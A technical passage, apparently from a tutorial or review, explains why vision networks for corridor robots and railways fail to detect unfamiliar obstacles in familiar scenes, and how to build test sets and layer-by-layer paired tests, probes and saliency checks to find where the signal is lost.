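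Ming and colleagues found a similar effect with faces. They trained a network to tell grey hair from other hair, using photographs in which most grey-haired people were men. With the detection threshold set to accept 95% of photographs like those in training, 71% of pictures of bald men and 14% of unrelated pictures were also accepted (FPR@95).

These experiments removed a known object from a familiar scene, whereas the box is an unknown object added to one. That probably makes the box harder to detect. A lake without a bird lacks the bird features that the label is supposed to depend on, but a corridor with a box in it still has the walls that indicate the robot should go straight.

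Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects in a picture first and scoring each one separately. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) did this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The system, based on the familiarity hypothesis, computed a max logit for each animal inside its own bounding box, averaged these values over the picture, and combined the average with other signals. Its AUROC for pictures with new species was 0.83.

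Averaging over the boxes can bring back the original problem. If three known animals have max logits of 8 and a new one has 2, the average is 6.5. The method also needs a detector to draw the boxes. Tematelewo uses an existing animal detector and acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't test whether a detector can find new kinds of object. The corridor robot would need a detector that draws boxes around things it has never seen.

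### How average pooling dilutes a small object

The class score also barely changes because networks like ResNet-50 average each of their last feature maps. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step, called *global average pooling*, which reduces overfitting and makes the result depend less on where objects are in the image. *Wise-SrNet* (2021) describes a typical case in which the last maps are 7×7, so each average covers 49 cells.

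Suppose a box changes a 2×2 block of cells in one map by 3.0 each and leaves the other 45 alone. The average changes by

4 × 3.0 / 49 = 0.245

which is about 8% of the local change. If the object filled the picture and changed all 49 cells by 3.0, the average would change by the full 3.0.

*Wise-SrNet* argues that averaging loses more information when the maps are larger, for example 16×16. This holds if the object covers a fixed number of cells, since 4 of 256 is only 1.6%. But if the larger map comes from a higher-resolution image of the same scene, the object covers about 21 cells, which is still 8% of the map.

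How much averaging hides the box depends on how the cells vary between clear frames. If they vary independently, averaging 49 of them also cuts the normal variation to a seventh, so the box stands out 4/7, or 57%, as much as it did in a single cell. If a change in the lighting moves all the cells together, averaging doesn't reduce the variation, and the box stands out only 8% as much.

In a network like ResNet-50, the logits are weighted sums of these averages, so the dilution carries over to them. Take the clear corridor with logits of 6.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for "straight", "left" and "right". Suppose that every cell contributes equally and that the four cells under the box stop contributing. Each logit shrinks to 45/49 of its value:

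| Scene | "Straight" | "Left" | "Right" | Probability of "straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.989 |
| Box in 4 of 49 cells | 5.51 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.984 |
| Object fills the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

In a real corridor, the middle of the floor probably contributes less than the walls, so the change could be even smaller, but it could also be larger if the box activates features with large weights.

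Max pooling over each whole map sometimes avoids the dilution. *Multi-resolution Outlier Pooling for Sorghum Classification* (2021) argues that average pooling suits features spread evenly over a picture and max pooling suits sparse ones. If the box's cells reach 3.5 and the highest value elsewhere is 1.0, the box raises the maximum by 2.5. But if a door frame already produces 4.0, the maximum doesn't change.

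*Needles in Haystacks* (2019) trained networks to classify pictures by the tiny objects in them. The type of pooling mattered only when the objects were very small compared with the picture. Because the correct class depended on these objects, training encouraged the networks to preserve a response to them up to the last feature maps. The robot's network wasn't trained to do this for unfamiliar objects, and changing the pooling can't restore a response that earlier layers have lost.

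### What the last weights leave out

Some of the information about an unfamiliar object may survive pooling and disappear only when the network computes the logits. This is the *attenuation hypothesis* of Rabinowitz and colleagues. Each label depends on only some of the final features, so training gives many of the others small weights for that label. These small weights help separate the known classes, but they also suppress features that could reveal an unfamiliar object.

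This is compatible with the familiarity hypothesis, which is about why the logits fall. Under the attenuation hypothesis, the final features also contain useful information that never reaches the logits.

To recover that information, COSTARR starts with the label that has the highest logit. It multiplies each final feature by that label's weight for the feature, as the network does, but doesn't add up the products. Instead, it joins the products and the unweighted features into one list. It measures how similar this list is to the average list for that label's training pictures by taking the cosine of the angle between them. It then rescales the highest logit to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the similarity.

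Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, using unknown pictures from several collections. One was NINCO, whose designers took care to leave out anything that belongs to an ImageNet class. With a ResNet-50, AUROC on NINCO was 0.816 for COSTARR and 0.729 for the max logit.

They also tested versions with parts removed. The next table gives the results on NINCO as a score that is higher when a version rejects more unknown pictures and labels more known ones correctly.

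| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| Weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Unweighted features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Both, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

The unweighted features beat the max logit in all three networks, so the final features contain useful information that the max logit loses. It is less clear that the small weights cause the loss. In ConvNeXtV2-H and Hiera-H, both much newer than ResNet-50, the weighted features do almost as well as the unweighted ones, even though the small weights have shrunk many of them. Most of the gain in these two networks seems to come from comparing a whole pattern of features instead of adding it up into one number.

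In ResNet-50, the weighted features do far worse, but that version also chooses the label by similarity, so part of its low result may come from mislabelling pictures of known objects. On the other collections, the version without the logit scored 0.001 or 0.002 higher than the full method in two comparisons.

The unknown pictures in these tests were also whole photographs of other things. The final features may be much less useful when the background is familiar. In the waterbird experiment by Ming and colleagues, replacing the logit-based score with the Mahalanobis distance on the features reduced FPR@95 from 37% to 0.8% for unrelated pictures, but only from 74% to 69% for the birdless scenes.

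*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this problem to the average features of each class. If most waterbirds in training are on water, the waterbird average is close to the features of an empty lake. The paper's method gives each class several averages, including separate ones for training pictures that resemble another class. On tests with familiar backgrounds, it improved FPR@95 by an average of 9.3% over the next-best method. It used pretrained networks without training them further, so their features had not narrowed to a single setting the way the corridor robot's probably have.

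### Telling the two kinds of loss apart

COSTARR's experiments start from the final features, so they can't show what earlier layers lost. To separate the two, engineers can photograph the same corridor with and without the box and compare three quantities:

- the change in the last feature maps, before pooling
- the change in the final features
- the change in the logits

Each change needs to be compared with the normal variation between clear frames at the same spot. If the box clearly changes the final features but not the logits, the last weights have suppressed the change, and an alarm on the final features could work. If the box changes a few cells of the last maps but not the final features, averaging has diluted the change. If even the last maps barely change while the first layers respond strongly, the signal was lost in the layers between them.

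A large change in the final features can leave the output untouched if it lies outside the few directions that the class scores use.

An unfamiliar object can also change the final features too little to stand out in any one of them, but consistently enough for a trained detector to pick up. Engineers might fit a linear classifier to the final features to separate frames with boxes from clear ones. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, show how easily a good result from such a classifier can mislead. They fitted detectors to the final features of networks trained on CIFAR-100, using both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. When the unfamiliar test pictures came from the same collection as those used for fitting, a linear detector's average AUROC was 0.945. When they came from a collection new to the detector, it was 0.747, below the 0.808 of a simple distance-based score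 fitted without any unfamiliar pictures.

If a linear classifier could use the robot's final features to separate new frames containing a box from clear ones, that would show that information about boxes reaches those features. It wouldn't show that the classifier can also detect a ladder or a bucket. To test that, the engineers would have to fit the classifier without any pictures of ladders or buckets and use those pictures only for the test.

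## Building a test set that can show the failure

The engineers can't run any of those comparisons yet, because all their recordings show clear corridors. They usually check the network with a *validation set*, frames they keep out of training to estimate how it will do on new pictures. If those frames come from the same recordings, they show clear corridors too.

Suppose two networks give the same outputs on clear corridors, but when a box blocks the way, one lowers the probability of "straight" to 0.4 and the other doesn't respond to the box. On 2,000 validation frames of clear corridors, both label the same 1,960 correctly and score 98%. Another 100,000 clear frames would give a more precise estimate of their accuracy but wouldn't distinguish the two networks.

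Engineers often save several versions of a network during training and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy, as *Domain Feature Collapse* did. If the validation frames contain no obstacles, that choice doesn't take into account how the network responds to them. Mantegazza and colleagues provide validation sets with their robot recordings for decisions such as when to stop training, and these sets contain only normal frames.

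Clear frames are still useful for setting an alarm's threshold, since the rule "accept 95% of normal frames" requires only normal frames. They can be used to measure false alarms but not misses.

### How many obstacles are enough

Let m be the miss rate, the share of obstacles that an alarm fails to flag. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

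m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A higher miss rate would have given a more than 95% chance of at least one miss. With no trials, the probability of seeing no misses is 1 for any miss rate m, so seeing none is compatible with an alarm that misses everything.

| Independent trials, no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

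One miss in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The bound also applies only to the mix of obstacles in the test. If the 300 trials are split evenly among six kinds of obstacle, 50 each, the bound for any one kind is 5.8%, even with no misses.

The hard part of building the test set is making the trials independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 300 frames of the same box in ten seconds, which is closer to one trial than to 300. *Hazard Detection for Robotic Applications as Visual Anomaly Detection* (Mantegazza, 2024) describes a dataset, Hazards&Robots, with 84,576 anomalous test frames. If an alarm caught all of them and every frame counted as a trial, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.004%. But the dataset comes from a little over 550 drives, some through clear corridors, so the bound could be no lower than about 0.5%.

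The sample is even smaller for a claim about new kinds of object, because the dataset has only 20 kinds of anomaly. An alarm that caught all 20 could still miss 14% of kinds, and even that figure assumes the 20 are a random sample of everything that might turn up in a corridor.

### Listing the obstacles and staging them

Building the test set starts with a list of object types, their sizes, their distances from the camera and their contrast with the floor. The list depends on the robot. Mantegazza points out that loose screws can puncture inflated tyres but don't matter to a drone. The distances should start from the robot's stopping distance. If the robot needs one metre to stop, a box that first triggers the alarm at 50 cm counts as a miss.

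The test set needs separate entries for an obstacle's kind and its distance, because both can affect how well a network outlines it. *A Universal Railway Obstacle Detection System Based on Optical-Flow Guided Semi-Supervised Segmentation* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the overlap between a network's outline of an obstacle and the true outline on a test railway, where 1 is a perfect match. For rocks, the overlap fell from 0.95 at 5–10 metres to 0.73 at 50–70 metres. For branches, it fell from 0.87 to 0.58 over the same distances.

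The test set should also vary where objects appear. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add thousands of unusual objects to street pictures. An object's position affected detection more than what the object was, and detectors kept missing objects in the same scenes even when the objects changed. Placing twenty objects in different spots therefore makes a stronger test than placing them all in the same spot.

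Next, the engineers record real obstacles wherever that is safe. For its short drives, Mantegazza's team placed an object two metres ahead of the robot, drove towards it while keeping it in view, stopped 5 cm away and backed up. Each drive therefore covers every distance in that range. The team also recorded by day and by night and moved the furniture, which makes it harder for an alarm to do well by recognising a particular recording session.

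They excluded any frame in which the anomaly wasn't clearly visible at 512×512 pixels from the test set. This keeps the labels reliable, but it probably makes the results on thin or distant objects look better than they would be in use. The corridor robot's engineers could instead keep such frames and report the results on them separately.

### Pasting objects into clear scenes

Nobody can leave a sofa on a working railway line to see whether a train notices it. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* therefore built a test set called FishyRails by pasting:

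1. Take the official test pictures of RailSem19, a public collection of railway scenes, and train the networks only on obstacle-free pictures from its training part.
2. Cut objects out of the PASCAL photographs along their marked outlines.
3. Paste them into the railway scenes, then smooth the borders, correct the brightness, and add motion blur, depth blur and noise.
4. Save a mask that marks which pixels belong to the obstacle.

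The result is 7,142 images with masks. If several share a background or an object, they count as fewer independent trials. PASCAL also has no rocks or fallen branches, so FishyRails can't measure misses on two of the most likely obstacles on a track.

The blending steps follow Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, who pasted objects into street scenes. To smooth a border, software mixes the two pictures:

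pixel = α × object + (1 − α) × background

where α falls from 1 inside the object to 0 outside it over a few pixels. Take a box of brightness 180 on a floor of brightness 120. With a hard border, the vertical-edge filter described earlier gives 3 × (180 − 120) = 180. If the brightness instead rises through 135, 150 and 165, the filter gives at most 3 × 30 = 90. A camera lens blurs real edges in much the same way, so a hard paste can activate the shallow layers more strongly than a real box would.

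Brightness correction moves the object's brightness towards that of the pixels it covers. This also reduces the object's contrast, so the engineers should record contrast after pasting. Depth blur depends on the object's position in the picture, and the added noise imitates camera noise.

Size needs care too. Blum and colleagues chose sizes and positions at random, because they wanted any part of the scene to be a possible place for an anomaly. A test of obstacles needs objects that stand on the floor at a believable size. For railways, Guo and colleagues used the point where the two rails appear to meet:

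width at a row = width at the bottom row × d / D

where d is how far the row lies below the meeting point and D is how far the bottom row does. The same rule works for corridor walls. Suppose a corridor two metres wide spans 480 pixels at a row 300 pixels below the meeting point. At 150 pixels below, it spans 240, so a 40 cm box standing there should be 48 pixels wide. If the software then shrinks the frame from 512 to 64 pixels, the classifier gets a box 6 pixels wide.

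Blum and colleagues left out the steps that need a 3D model of the object, such as matching shadows. A box pasted this way casts no shadow and has no reflection in a shiny floor, so it may be harder to detect than a real one.

### When the pasting gives the object away

Pasting can also make detection too easy, because a detector may respond to the border or to a mismatch in noise rather than to the object. Blum and colleagues improved their blending between the March and June 2019 versions of the benchmark. The table gives *average precision* (AP) in percent, which is high when obstacle pixels get the highest anomaly scores. Random scores give an AP equal to the share of obstacle pixels.

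| Anomaly score | Pasted, March | Pasted, June | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Softmax entropy | 23.6 | 23.8 | 2.9 |
| Extra "void" class | 52.9 | 56.8 | 10.3 |
| Dirichlet network | 27.7 | 43.6 | 34.3 |
| Feature density | 78.9 | 41.9 | 4.3 |

Softmax entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the labels. The void class is an extra label, trained on pixels that fit none of the other labels. The Dirichlet network is trained to output high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Feature density measures how rare a pixel's deep features are in the training images.

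Feature density was the best score in March by a wide margin, but its AP almost halved in June. Blum and colleagues took the drop as a sign that such scores are sensitive to visual appearance. Better blending may not be the only reason, since the June version also had new objects. The test on real objects differed further, because the objects were much smaller and lay in streets unlike those in training. Even so, choosing a score by the March results would have meant using one of the weakest on real objects.

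Training on pasted pictures can build in the same mistake. In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), the sharp borders of pasted obstacles made a network oversensitive to fine texture, so it raised false alarms on rough road surfaces. The remedy was to blur the pictures and add noise. *CutPaste* (2021) deliberately trained a network to recognise pasted patches. The network had an average AUROC of 0.983 on pictures with pasted digits, squares, ellipses and hearts, even though some of those shapes were new to it. The shapes themselves were odd, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the border from that of the content.

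A control can separate them. For each test scene, the engineers paste a piece of the same floor, taken from a little to one side, with the same outline, blending and noise as the box. This patch contains no unfamiliar object, so an alarm that responds to it is responding to the pasting. Here is how two invented alarms might compare on 200 scenes:

| Version of the scene | Alarm A flags | Alarm B flags |
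|---|---|---|
| Clear original | 5% | 5% |
| Pasted floor | 60% | 7% |
| Pasted box | 65% | 65% |

The middle row shows that alarm A mostly detects pasting. Without that row, the two alarms would look equally good. The patch should come from the same height in the picture as the spot where it is pasted, so that its texture has the right scale. It also shouldn't cut through a line between floor tiles, because a broken line would be a real anomaly.

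*Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) rendered the same scene several times, changing only the type of blending, and trained a detector on all the versions so that it would ignore the blending. Such versions can also be used as a further check in a test set. If an alarm's score changes a lot between them, the score depends on the blending and not only on the box.

Neither check establishes that pasted boxes are as hard to detect as real ones. Mütze and colleagues compared real and generated objects directly by replacing the real objects in 179 street pictures with about 20 generated ones each. Faster R-CNN, an older object detector, missed 79% of the real objects but only 38% of the generated ones. YOLO-World, which searches for whatever a text prompt describes, missed 26% of the real ones and 49% of the generated ones with the prompt "object on the street". Grounding DINO, another detector of that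 type, missed 14% and 16% with the prompt "object". Because the difference varied by network, the corridor robot's engineers would need to physically stage some of their objects, paste cut-outs of the same objects into clear frames, and compare the results on their own network.

### Holding back whole kinds of object

Engineers need to keep some kinds of object entirely for the final test, because an object is no longer unfamiliar once they have used pictures of it to choose a threshold, a layer or a method. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a driving benchmark, BDD-Anomaly, that does this by moving every frame with a motorcycle, train or bicycle from the training and validation sets to the test set.

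A random split of the pictures doesn't have this effect. In *Enhancing Railway Obstacle Detection System Based on Incremental Learning* (2025), Guo and colleagues photographed rocks, parcels, steel boards, branches and pedestrians on two test tracks and used a random 80% of the pictures for training. That suited their question of whether a network forgets obstacles it learned earlier. But the remaining 20% shows the same kinds of obstacle at the same two sites, so it can't be used to measure how the network responds to an unfamiliar kind of obstacle.

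Artificial training examples can also introduce overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) found 20 kinds of object in its training vocabulary that matched objects in its test sets. Nine were road debris such as cardboard and tyres, and eleven were animals.

The result can depend on which kinds of object the engineers hold back, so one choice isn't enough. *Domain Feature Collapse* held back a random third of each dataset's classes, repeated this with five random choices, and found that the results varied noticeably. With six groups of objects, the robot's engineers could tune the alarm on four, test it on the other two, and rotate until they had tested it on every group. Boxes and crates should be in the same group, since an alarm tuned on one has practically been tuned on the other.

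### Keeping a clear version of every scene

For a pasted obstacle, the original picture is the clear version, as long as both pictures are resized and compressed the same way. For a staged obstacle, the engineers drive the same stretch again without the object. They then repeat the clear drive to measure how much two clear drives normally differ. The next section compares these pairs layer by layer.

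The pairs also show when an alarm responds to the place instead of the obstacle. In the benchmark of Blum and colleagues, the real objects lay in housing areas, industrial areas and large car parks. These places looked different from the training streets, and some methods raised many false alarms on the surroundings. If all the robot's box pictures came from a new corridor and all its clear pictures from an old one, an alarm that responded only to the new corridor could reach an AUROC of 1.

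### Test sets that already exist

The engineers could start from recordings that others have made. Mantegazza and colleagues published three sets in 2021, and Hazards&Robots extends the corridor one.

| Dataset | Recording | Normal training frames | Test frames | Anomalous share of test | Kinds of anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | simulated drone | 72,854 | 57,081 | 40% | 3 |
| Factory | real drone | 4,816 | 6,001 | 53% | 2 |
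| Corridors | real ground robot | 25,844 | 17,971 | 45% | 8 |
| Hazards&Robots 3.1 | real ground robot | 47,157 | 129,846 | 65% | 20 |

Many of these anomalies are not obstacles. The tunnel set has dust, wet ceilings and hanging roots, and the factory set has mist and a tape stretched between two walls. In Hazards&Robots, 42% of the anomalous test frames show either a defect, such as a badly tilted camera, or something attached to the robot. Averages can hide failures in these sets too. On the factory set, the whole-frame autoencoder of Mantegazza and colleagues had an overall AUROC of 0.90 but only 0.48 for the tape, the only anomaly in that set that a drone could collide with.

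Hazards&Robots is the closest match to the corridor robot because it includes boxes, cones and trolleys on corridor floors. It has no steering labels, though, and its robot always drove along the middle of the corridor, so the pictures for "left" and "right" would have to come from elsewhere. Its labels give the corridor but not the position, which rules out exact pairs. It also offers a second training set containing anomalies of the same 20 kinds as the test set. Engineers who tune on that set would have to remove the kinds they want to hold back.

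For railways, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested their network on pictures of obstacles staged at a 70-metre site with artificial rain and fog. The pictures are divided by distance into three groups of 200. The training pictures had people, animals and textures pasted into them, so pedestrians were the only kind of test obstacle the network had seen before. But the training backgrounds came from the same site, so the results don't show how well the network would do on another line.

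The most widely used benchmarks, which involve training a network on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and testing it on pictures from other collections, are the least suitable for showing this failure. Yang and colleagues note that the classes in these training sets differ in setting as well as in content. Features that respond to water or leaves help a network separate ships from frogs, so training preserves some response to the setting, and an alarm can use that response to recognise pictures from elsewhere. When all the training pictures come from a single corridor, the response can fade, as explained earlier.

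*Domain Feature Collapse* shows how misleading the usual benchmarks can be. On those benchmarks, pictures that look nothing like the training data are normally easier to detect than pictures that resemble it. With a network trained on satellite pictures, they were harder. Softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 41% on kinds of land missing from training, but 50% on pictures from other domains, such as handwritten digits and house numbers. An alarm's rank on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor reason to choose it for the corridor robot.

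## Following one object through the layers

The engineers can use a *paired test* to find out where the network loses the box. They run two pictures through the network, a clear picture of a corridor and the same picture with a box pasted in. At each layer, they check whether the box changes the feature maps more than ordinary differences between clear pictures do.

### The paired test, step by step

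1. Run both pictures through the trained network and save every feature map. Switch off dropout and any other step that adds randomness during training.
2. At each layer, subtract the clear picture's maps from the box picture's maps, cell by cell.
3. Keep only the cells whose receptive fields touch the box.
4. Square the remaining differences, average them over all cells and filters, and take the square root. Call the result d.
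5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with two clear pictures of the same spot from separate drives, using the same cells. Call the result n, the normal difference.
6. Divide d by n.

Suppose the robot's network has the same five convolutional layers as PilotNet and takes pictures of 200×200 pixels, and the box covers 24×24 of them. For step 3, the number of cells to keep along one side of a map is

cells = (box width + receptive field − 1) / spacing

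where the spacing is now that of the layer itself, not of the layer below. Layer 1 has a receptive field of 5 and a spacing of 2, which gives (24 + 5 − 1) / 2 = 14 of the 98 cells per side, or 2% of the map. Layer 5 has a receptive field of 61 and a spacing of 8, which gives 10.5 of 18 cells per side, or about a third of the map. If the engineers averaged over whole maps instead, d would be 7 times smaller in layer 1 but only 1.7 times smaller in layer 5, and much of the shallow response would disappear from the result.

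With a pasted box, every cell outside the selection should be identical in both runs. If any cell differs, the files probably differ somewhere else, for example because the software compressed them separately. With a staged box, the shadow and reflection count as part of the object.

Dividing by n makes the layers comparable. If one layer's values were ten times larger, d and n would both grow tenfold and the ratio would stay the same. The two clear pictures have to differ as much as clear pictures do in normal operation. Consecutive frames from a parked robot differ only by camera noise, so n would be tiny and even a trivial response would give a high ratio. If the camera is several centimetres further left on the second drive, every wall edge moves and n becomes large, especially in the first layers.

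These are constructed results for one pasted box:

| Layer | Box against clear (d) | Clear against clear (n) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The box changes layer 1 far more than a repeat drive does, but by layer 4 its effect is smaller than normal variation. One pair is a single trial, so the engineers would repeat the test over many scenes and objects and report the median ratio and its spread for each layer.

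### Reading a ratio below 1

A ratio of 0.25 means the box changes the layer a quarter as much as an ordinary repeat drive does. An alarm that measures only the overall size of a change would miss the box.

Layer 5 may still contain the information, though. Suppose the normal differences in layer 5 spread evenly over 100 independent directions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. Their total size is √100 × 0.1 = 1.0. If the box always adds 0.25 in the same direction, the ratio is 0.25, but the shift along that direction is 2.5 standard deviations. A detector that measured only that direction would have an AUROC of about 0.96. The engineers would have to find the direction first, and a ladder might shift the features in a different direction.

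Ratios from staged boxes need a different reading. A pasted pair differs only by the box, but a staged pair comes from two drives, so it also contains the normal variation. If the two effects are independent, then

staged ratio = √(1 + pasted ratio²)

A pasted ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a staged ratio of 1.28, and 0.25 corresponds to 1.03. A staged ratio close to 1 therefore means the box has almost no effect. A staged ratio noticeably below 1 probably means the two clear drives were badly aligned, or the box covered something that varies, such as a reflection of the ceiling lights.

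### An untrained network and a familiar object

Part of the ratio's fall from 6.0 to 0.25 may come from the network's architecture rather than its training. Receptive fields grow with depth, so the box fills less of each one, and many of the selected cells in layer 5 touch it only at the edge. The engineers can estimate this effect by running the same pictures, including the clear pairs, through several networks with the same architecture and different random weights, since any one network could be unusual.

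The second control uses a familiar object. The engineers paste a doorway of about the same size and contrast as the box onto a bare stretch of wall, then rerun the test on the trained network. The table continues the constructed example.

| Layer | Box, trained network | Box, untrained network | Doorway, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
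| 4 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

In the untrained network, the ratio for the box falls from 5.0 to 2.0, so the architecture explains part of the decline. But it can't explain why the trained network's ratio at layer 5 is only an eighth of the untrained network's. If the engineers started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, they should also test that network as it was before the corridor training. Otherwise they can't tell whether the loss came from the corridor training or the ImageNet pretraining.

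The doorway's high ratio at layer 5 shows that the test can detect a response there. Without that result, the box's low ratio might come from a programming error or from badly matched clear pairs.

A doorway helps the network choose between "left" and "right", so it differs from the box in usefulness as well as familiarity. A fire extinguisher that hangs in many training corridors is familiar but doesn't help with the label. If its ratio falls as steeply as the box's, the network may be suppressing everything irrelevant to the label, familiar or not. Also pasting the box onto the wall would show whether the network ignores the floor.

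### A probe at each layer

The engineers can look for a consistent direction, like the one in the earlier example, by fitting a *linear probe* to each layer. The probe is a linear classifier, like the decoder Hermann and Lampinen used, trained to predict whether a box is present while the network's weights stay fixed. With equal numbers of clear and box pictures, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Both pictures in a pair have to go into the same set, either for fitting or for testing. The test pictures should also come from different corridors and show different kinds of object from the pictures used for fitting.

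An untrained network is a necessary control here too. Hermann and Lampinen made pictures of large letters composed of many copies of a smaller letter. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet could identify the large letter or the small one with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A successful probe on the robot's network would therefore not prove that training had built a response to boxes, because the probe could be using information that random filters also pass on.

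A probe also can't show that the classifier uses the information. If the box's shift of 0.25 in one direction occurs in the final features, it changes the logit for "straight" by 0.25 times the label's weight along that direction. With a weight of 0.02, the logit changes by 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, which has practically no effect on the probability. A detector using the same shift reaches an AUROC of 0.96, but the classifier still predicts "straight" and the robot drives into the box.

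The engineers can test this in a shallower layer by removing the probe's direction from the features and running the rest of the network. If the logits stay the same, the classifier wasn't using that direction.

*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated car that plans with a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop after each possible action. The researchers trained a probe to recognise obstacles from the model's internal state. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 when the state included the current camera picture. However, the planner chose its actions by comparing predicted states, where the probe's AUROC was 0.79 after one predicted step and 0.71 after fifteen. Once the researchers removed the parts of the system that received the obstacles' exact coordinates, the car avoided none of the obstacles. The planner's own uncertainty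 measure gave no warning either, since its AUROC for obstacles was 0.52, close to chance.

The loss in that experiment happened over predicted time steps, not over the layers of a classifier, and the obstacles were familiar because the researchers had trained the model with obstacle labels. They also tested only one trained model. They trained the probe on states that included a camera image, so it may simply work poorly on predicted states. Kwon and colleagues point out that a constant mismatch would cause a single drop instead of a steady decline. But the mismatch could also grow with each step, and they say a probe trained on predicted states would be a cleaner test.

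Much larger networks can have the same problem. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) tested robots controlled by models that combine vision and language in simulated kitchens. They swapped one obstacle for another, such as a baby for a trash bin, and kept the obstacle's position, the room and the route the same. The models could tell which obstacles called for more caution, but the robots did not consistently slow down near them or keep farther away.

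A probe's failure is also ambiguous. The information may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't extract, or the engineers may have had too few pairs to find the right direction.

### Blurring or covering the object

The paired test requires a recording of the corridor without the box. If the box is already there in the engineers' only recording, they can blur it and see which activations change. Dietterich and Guyer did this for the final features of a PASCAL classifier, and the same comparison works at every layer.

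Blurring the box removes its sharp edges but leaves a patch of roughly the same brightness. If blurring spreads the box's change in brightness of 60 evenly over 20 pixels, the vertical-edge filter's response falls from 180 to 18. The response of a filter that detects bright areas would hardly change. So if blurring has little effect on a deep layer, either the layer didn't respond to the box or it responds to the blurred patch in the same way. The engineers should also blur an equal area of plain floor to measure how much blurring alone changes the layer's response.

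Another option is to cover part of the picture. *Combining Optimal Control and Learning for Visual Navigation in Novel Environments* (2019) describes an indoor robot whose network predicts the next point to drive to. The researchers set a rectangular patch of the picture to zero at different positions and measured how much the predicted point changed. The prediction depended on walls, doorways and obstacles such as trash cans.

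This test could mislead on the corridor robot, because a black rectangle on the floor is itself an unfamiliar object. If covering the box doesn't change the output, the network may be ignoring the box, the rectangle or both.

### What a saliency mask leaves out

Engineers often inspect a network with a *saliency mask*, a picture that highlights the regions thought to matter most to its output. The mask that Bojarski and colleagues used for PilotNet combines the feature maps of all the convolutional layers:

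1. Average all the maps in each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the one below it.
3. Multiply the two, cell by cell.
4. Enlarge the result and multiply it by the next averaged map down, and repeat until the mask is the size of the picture.
5. Rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1.

The mask multiplies the values from all the layers, so a region needs a response in every layer to appear in it. Suppose the averaged values at the box are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02 from layer 1 to layer 5, and the values at a wall edge are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Ignoring the enlargement, the products are 0.0003 for the box and 0.52 for the wall. The box is as strong as the wall in layer 1 but about 1,600 times weaker in the mask. If its value in layer 5 were 0, it would not appear in the mask at all.

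Someone who looked only at the mask might conclude that the network had never responded to the box. To find where the response stopped, the engineers should look at each layer's averaged map separately. Even these maps can hide a strong response from a single filter. If one filter out of 64 responds to the box with a value of 3.2 and the others don't respond, the average is only 0.05. The paired test is more sensitive to such a response because it squares each filter's difference before averaging, which gives large differences more weight.

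An object can also appear in the mask without affecting the output, because the mask calculation leaves out the fully connected layers that compute the steering. Bojarski and colleagues therefore tested whether the highlighted regions controlled PilotNet's steering. They shifted these regions and a 30-pixel margin around them sideways, leaving the rest of the picture in place. Across 200 pictures, this changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole picture did. Shifting only the background changed it much less.

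This supports the mask as a whole but not each object in it. The test moved all the highlighted regions together, so the highlighted construction vehicle may have had little influence on the steering. For the robot, the engineers could paste the box slightly to the left or right and check whether the logits change.

Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, used these masks to detect unfamiliar inputs to a steering network. They trained an autoencoder to rebuild the masks of familiar road pictures and treated a poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty. They preferred masks to camera pictures, which contain details that shouldn't affect steering, such as the shapes of clouds. As a check, they compared masks from a network trained on real steering angles with masks from one trained on random angles. Only the masks from the first network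 picked out features like the edge of the road.

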